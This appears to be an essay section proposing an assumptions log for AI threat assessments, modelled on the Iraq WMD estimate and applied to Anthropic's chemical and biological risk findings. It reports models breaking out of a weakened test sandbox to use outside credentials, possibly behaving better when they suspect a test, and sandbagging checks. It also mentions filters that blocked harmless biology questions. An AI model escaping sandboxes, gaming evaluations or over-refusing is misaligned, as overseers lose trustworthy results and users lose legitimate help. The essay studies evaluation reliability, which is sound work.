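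METR's most useful example of an unstated assumption is in its review of Anthropic's general Risk Report of February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how people used the model. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim.

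The argument had left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. Anyone who concluded from the argument that the risk was very low had to assume that anything short of full automation was safe. A survey that asked only about full automation could not expose that assumption. If a model made every researcher three times as fast but could not replace any of them, they could all truthfully answer that it had not automated their jobs, and the survey would look reassuring.

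METR also thought that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a negative one. The mistake may have changed little, but it meant that missing information counted as evidence for the company's conclusion.

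METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone, but by then it also had the results of its own tests of the model and had seen no public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The tests are the better evidence. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring on its own, because a company that had automated an important line of research might keep quiet about it.

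METR wrote a second review that took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. This updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Readers could therefore accept the conclusion provisionally, but they should not reuse the argument for the next model, because the same argument could support a false conclusion as models improve.

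Anthropic's policy requires such a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. The company itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it wrongly decides that a model has not, the error can also remove the requirement for an outside check of that decision.

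The Long-Term Benefit Trust can close this gap because, since April 2026, it has had the power to request a review of any Risk Report. In the blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that the Trust had not used that power for the August report and urged it to do so next time.

METR has also tried writing the assessment itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. METR stated at the front of the report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Outsiders still had to trust METR's judgment of what was important, but did not have to rely on a developer's account of its own models.

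## An assumptions log for an AI threat assessment

An assumptions log is a separate list of the assumptions behind an assessment, with the evidence for each, what would disprove it, and who disagrees. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to require one. The Iraq estimate is a good guide to what a log should include, because most of the estimate's errors involved something the analysts could have written down but did not. The inquiries into the estimate reported long before anyone wrote AI threat assessments, so applying the Iraq record to AI is an inference rather than one of their findings.

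### Eight fields

| Field | What to write | Error of 2002 it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence, labeled as a belief or a precaution | Analysts stated an inference as a fact |
| Assumption | What must be true for the claim to hold | Nobody wrote down the assumption about Saddam Hussein's motives |
| Evidence and origin | The type of evidence, who produced it, and when | Most of the evidence dated from before 1999 |
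| Independent lines | How many pieces of evidence could be wrong separately | One defector supplied about 100 reports |
| Disproof | A result, named in advance, that would count against the assumption | Analysts explained failed searches away |
| Effect if it fails | The new probability, or the new wording of the claim | Doubts about the trucks never reached the conclusion |
| Disagreement | Who disagrees, why, and what the majority replies | "Most agencies" hid who the experts were |
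| Revisit | A date or event | The CIA kept its judgments after inspectors returned |

The label in the first field matters more for AI than it did for Iraq, because a developer may restrict a model without believing it is dangerous.

### Which finding to log

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them. CB-2 covers new weapons and depends on whether the model can replace a leading specialist. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

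Anthropic explains there that Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anyone logging the Opus 5.5 finding therefore has to check the evidence on Mythos 5.1. They also have to check the evidence on Mythos 5, released in June, because Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 partly by whether it had overcome that model's weaknesses. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic also cleared Opus 5 on the grounds that it was about as capable as Mythos.

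In June Anthropic called its judgment on Mythos 5 much less clear than its judgments on previous models. It did not repeat this warning in the chemical and biological section of the Mythos 5.1 card. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 afresh, so it did not simply base one judgment on another, as the agencies did with Iraq's chemical weapons. But later findings that refer to Mythos 5 still depend partly on that less clear judgment, and a log should record the doubt alongside each of them.

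### The log filled in

The entries below come from the chemical and biological risks section of Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1. "Not stated" means only that this section does not state it. The first table covers the two claims.

| Field | New weapons (CB-2) | Known weapons (CB-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold | Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does |
| Belief or precaution | Belief | Precaution; "difficult to say with full confidence" |
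| Type of evidence | Human-run tests; automated tests of biological design | Human-run tests; automated tests on known agents |
| Independent lines | Not stated | Not stated |
| Disagreement | One chemistry expert scored the model far below two others; internal dissent not stated | Not stated |
| Revisit | No date stated; Anthropic assesses each new model | The same |

The second table lists assumptions behind the CB-2 finding. Anthropic states the first in its definition of the threshold, and the others are inferred from its reasoning.

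| Assumption | Evidence and origin | Disproof | Effect if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce expertise is the main barrier to new weapons | Evidence not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Four weaknesses keep the model from replacing a specialist | Expert panels, a tabletop exercise, and Anthropic's own science fellows | Not stated | The finding loses its main support, since Anthropic calls them "disqualifying" |
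| The version people tested resembles the released one | Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in both | Not stated | Doubts about this already "modestly reduce" Anthropic's confidence |
| Testers got the most out of the model | Better prompting helped somewhat, but gaps remained | Not stated | Not stated |
| Short exercises show what a team could do over months | Anthropic concedes that time-limited tests may miss some risks | Not stated | Not stated |

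The column for evidence that would disprove the assumption is empty because Anthropic does not state how many of the four weaknesses would have to shrink, or by how much, before a model crossed the threshold. The weaknesses are a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgment, misreading of the scientific literature, and poor calibration on technical details.

The question became more pressing with the next version, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the new tabletop exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic again found that the model did not cross CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the finding but asked what higher number would have changed it. If Anthropic had named a number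 before the exercise, readers could tell whether 15 days was close to it.

The automated tests do little to support the finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. The model matched top human performers at designing and predicting biological sequences. Anthropic describes these tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators of the ability to design new sequences. Failing them would have meant that the model probably lacked the ability, but passing doesn't show whether it has it. The finding therefore depends on the human-run tests.

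Those tests gave mixed results. No expert on the panels rated the model's help as equal to a world-leading expert's. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. If the first two scores were 3, the median is 3 and the average is 2, so the summary depends on how one treats a single dissenter.

In the tabletop exercise for Mythos 5.1, five teams used the model to plan a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists'. The organizers concluded that generalists had largely closed the gap in expertise, though specialists still noticed details that the model missed. This is evidence against Anthropic's view that the model cannot replace a specialist. But the specialists also used the model, and nobody showed that they were world leaders in their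 field. A more direct test would compare generalists who have the model with leading specialists who do not. The log could state in advance that the assumption fails if graders rate the two groups equally in two separate exercises.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The CB-1 threshold is about people with little training, and written tests are a poor guide to what they can do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help such people with laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five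 tasks that together modeled the steps for producing a virus. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks.

| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (just short of statistical significance) |
| Success on a typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

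The models made no significant difference to the main result, but only nine people completed the core tasks, so the interval is very wide. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, the interval includes success rates with models from about 1.6% to 17%. The researchers calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The pooled estimate across all five tasks suggests a modest benefit. The researchers added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. People with models also got further through almost every procedure, though they did not finish more often.

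The trial ended in August 2025, a year before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The researchers warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis, so more skilled users might have done better. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder.

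There is some evidence from newer models, but it covers only written protocols. In a virology trial, people using Anthropic's Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, compared with 11.6 for people using only the internet, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarizes the company's April 2026 system card. People who write better protocols may still fail in the laboratory, so the result updates only part of the older trial's findings.

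A log entry for the trial by Hong and colleagues would record its result, interval and date, and count it as one independent line of evidence on CB-1. It would also name the funders, which included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each funder had one representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The trial provides very little evidence on CB-2, which concerns experts with ample resources.

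The researchers also recorded predictions, as the log requires. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Because the predictions were recorded as numbers, anyone can see that the respondents overestimated both how easy the work was and how much the models would help.

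### When "could help" becomes "would cause harm"

Analysts inferred Iraq's intended use of the aluminum tubes from what it could do with them. People assessing AI threats could easily make a similar inference. A model that beats virologists on a written test could help someone make a weapon, but that alone does not show that releasing it would lead to an attack.

How much harm follows depends on at least three quantities. If N people seriously try each year, each has a chance p of succeeding without the model, and the model multiplies that chance by r, then the expected number of additional successes a year is:

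N × p × (r − 1)

Suppose r is 1.42 and p is 1 in 1,000. If 10 people try each year, the model adds 0.0042 successes a year, or about one every 240 years. If 1,000 people try each year, the same model adds 0.42 successes a year, or one every two to three years. Capability tests can help estimate r, but not N, the number of people who try.

Anthropic mostly avoids this error in the Mythos 5.1 card by treating high scores as insufficient on their own, but readers are more likely to make it. In September 2026, the company said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Much legitimate biology could also support weapons development, so readers can't tell from that phrase what the scientists intended.

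Capability deserves more weight in an AI threat assessment than it did in the dispute about the tubes. Iraq was a single buyer with a single purpose, which analysts could try to determine, whereas a widely available model has millions of users with different purposes. Even if a developer shows that most of them are harmless, the others could still use the model to cause harm.

### When more testing looks like more capability

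US analysts saw more suspicious trucks in Iraq after they began taking more photographs. AI evaluators can make the same mistake if they test a new model harder than the old one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. With one attempt it succeeds 10% of the time, and with eight it succeeds at least once 57% of the time:

1 − 0.9^8 = 0.57

If evaluators gave last year's model one attempt and this year's model eight, they would see a large improvement even if the two models were equally capable. Anthropic guarded against this in its sequence-design test by giving each model eight attempts.

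Changes to the test can have a similar effect. When Anthropic updated the settings of a virology knowledge test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking although neither model had changed. Anthropic disclosed both sets of scores and said the differences were not meaningful. A log should record the number of attempts, the time allowed and the test version next to each score, so that readers can check whether two results are comparable.

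Extra effort is more informative with AI than it was with the trucks, though. A model that solves a problem on its eighth attempt without cheating can solve it at least sometimes, so harder testing can reveal real capability. But it can't show that capability has grown unless evaluators test the older models equally hard.

### Many tests with the same flaw

One fabricator's story about mobile biological weapons plants reached analysts in about 100 reports. Multiple AI tests can also be less independent than they appear, and the resulting error can overstate or understate the threat.

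Many biology benchmarks use questions that experts wrote in technical language. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests may overstate how much a model helps novices, who may not know what to ask or may fail to recognize a wrong answer. Ten benchmarks of this kind could all exaggerate the danger for the same reason.

The human-run tests of Mythos 5.1 may have had the opposite problem. Most participants used an earlier version from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards, so that it would not refuse dangerous requests. It sometimes refused or performed poorly anyway, and Anthropic suspects that its disqualifying weaknesses were somewhat worse than the released model's. The expert panels, the tabletop teams and Anthropic's fellows could all have underestimated Mythos 5.1 because they used the same flawed version.

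A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model has the dangerous ability, and each test has a 20% chance of missing it. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw that makes every test miss it. With three tests, the chance that all of them miss the ability is:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.107

If the tests were fully independent, the chance that all three would miss an ability the model has would be 0.2³, or 0.008. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the ability, and that the tests never give false positives. After three tests find nothing, that probability should fall to about 0.3% if the tests are independent, but only to about 4.4% if they might share the flaw. More tests of the same kind would barely help, because the 10% chance of a shared flaw would remain. These numbers are illustrative.

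Anthropic disclosed the flaw and said it was working on a fix. It also observed similar weaknesses in the released model, so the flaw is less likely to explain the whole result. In the log, the three human-run tests should count as more than one line of evidence but fewer than three.

### Good behavior in a test the model may recognize

When inspectors found nothing, the CIA concluded that Iraq had hidden its weapons well. Someone who distrusts an AI model can similarly claim that it behaved well in tests because it knew it was being tested. This suspicion is reasonable, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

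Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, and the model could complete most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. The lower rate may mean that the model behaves better or that it is better at recognizing tests.

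The second explanation becomes testable once someone states what it predicts. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never escapes when it recognizes a test and otherwise behaves exactly like Mythos 5.1. If u is the share of tasks it does not recognize as tests, then:

0.21 × u = 0.031, so u = 0.15

Recognition can explain the entire improvement only if the model recognized about 85% of the tasks as tests. The figure would have to be higher if Mythos 5.1 also recognized some of them, because its 21% escape rate would then already include good behavior in recognized tests. If the explanation is right, the model should also escape in at least 21% of the tasks it takes to be real. Evaluators can check this by sorting the tasks by whether the model showed suspicion. A rate of about 3% in both groups would cast serious doubt on the explanation.

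A defender could reply that the model recognized the tests without showing it. That may be true, but it needs its own prediction, such as worse behavior in real use or signs of recognition inside the model that interpretability researchers could detect. Without one, no result could count against the defender's suspicion. The opposite mistake is to take good behavior at face value even when the model openly suspects a test. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic itself says the model's suspicion makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

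Sandbagging raises the same question about capability tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Finding none in a sample this size would suggest a rate below about 0.3%, but only for sandbagging that is visible in the transcript. thezvi doubts that it will stay visible in future models' transcripts, so the log should include the assumption that it will.

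### Rerunning tests, and who wants which answer

AI developers can test a model again whenever they doubt a result, so they have less excuse for relying on an untested assumption than the analysts of 2002, who could not visit Iraq. Anthropic could repeat the human-run tests with a version of Mythos 5.1 that lacks the suspected flaw. The log could therefore name a specific experiment, and a date, for checking the assumption that the two versions resemble each other.

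Outsiders can do this only with the developer's permission. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to assess whether the model could speed up AI research. It did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR signed off on it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) tells customers that METR and another outside organization tested the model before release. This is true, but a reader could wrongly assume that METR checked the finding on chemical and biological weapons.

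Developers' interests also differ from those of the agencies in 2002, which had more to fear from missing a weapon than from wrongly reporting one. A developer that finds a serious danger may have to delay or restrict a product, so its errors may tend to understate risk.

thezvi accuses Anthropic of such an error in another part of the Mythos 5.2 assessment. By his account, METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, which involves a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, so it does not prove the finding wrong. But an estimate just below the threshold, with a range that extends well above it, is a poor basis for a confident "no".

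Developers may also have incentives to overstate a threat. In the fall of 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. Its shares were up 8% after the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times. One price movement proves little, but a reputation for caution may be worth money to a developer, which might also like customers to think its models are powerful enough to be dangerous. The log should therefore record who produced each piece of evidence and what they stood to gain, without assuming which way they erred.

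### Precaution and belief

AI developers sometimes reverse the burden of proof, as the analysts did with Iraq. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make weapons, and released it in 2025 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic again "conservatively" assumes that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities.

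This is justified as long as everyone understands that it is a decision about what to do. If safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of L should the model prove dangerous, they are worth having when the probability of danger is greater than:

C ÷ L

If the loss that safeguards would prevent is 1,000 times their cost, they are worth having whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.1%. A reader who knows only that Anthropic applied them therefore cannot tell whether the company thinks danger is 1% likely or 90% likely. Being unable to rule out danger is a sufficient reason for the safeguards but very weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

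A later author would repeat the error of 2002 by treating the precaution as a fact. For example, a developer might write that it cannot rule out dangerous help from a model. A second report might then list the model among those with dangerous capabilities, and a third might count such models as evidence that the danger is growing. Labeling the claim a "precaution" in the log would make this harder, because anyone who copied the claim would have to copy or remove the label.

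Calling a decision a precaution does not make it wise, since a government could also call a war a precaution. The comparison of C and L has to be honest, and a measure needs less evidence when its burden is small and developers can reverse it. Anthropic has already revised some of its safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with stricter filters. The filters blocked many harmless biology questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut these blocks by about 85% while still barring risky fields such as virology and toxicology. Each precaution therefore needs its own log entry stating when to revisit it, based on how much it hinders legitimate users as well as on new evidence of danger.

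Labels would also clarify an oddity in the Mythos 5.1 card. Anthropic found that neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-2, yet gave Mythos 5.1 broader biological safeguards because of its advanced capabilities. This is sensible for a model that may be near a threshold, but it means readers cannot tell how concerned the company was from the threshold finding alone. The log should list the safeguards decision separately, with the probability of danger that would justify it.

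The postponed training is a clearer case. According to HuffPost Greece, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay precautionary and said that no security incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. It would be wrong to cite the delay later as evidence that the company had found something alarming.

### Length, box-ticking and hazards

System cards are already long. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a detailed review of a 319-page card, thezvi admits to skipping parts. If even a regular reviewer skips pages, adding a 40-page log will hide assumptions as effectively as omitting them. The log should include only assumptions that would change the finding if they proved false. For Mythos 5.1, those might be the five in the table above, which fit on one page.

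Authors may also fill in the fields without thinking. An entry such as "This assumption would fail if new evidence contradicted it" fills the field for disproof but is useless. Intelligence analysts trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses did not always follow its steps, and there is little reason to expect busy safety teams to be more careful. A reviewer can catch such entries by asking whether any result expected before the next assessment could contradict the assumption. If, after a few assessments, the reviewer finds that no failed assumption has ever changed a finding, the log is probably a formality.

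If a published log entry explains exactly which weakness prevents a model from helping with a weapon, an attacker can learn what to work around. Hong and colleagues had experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the ethical risks of publishing their trial before authorizing it. A developer could have its log reviewed in the same way and publish only the type of evidence, the number of independent lines of evidence and the general nature of any dissent.

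The public version should keep every field and mark it "withheld" where the developer removes the contents. Readers then know that an answer exists and that an outside reviewer with access could check it. If a field is instead marked "not stated", perhaps nobody asked the question. Readers of the CIA's 2002 white paper had no sign that anything was missing.
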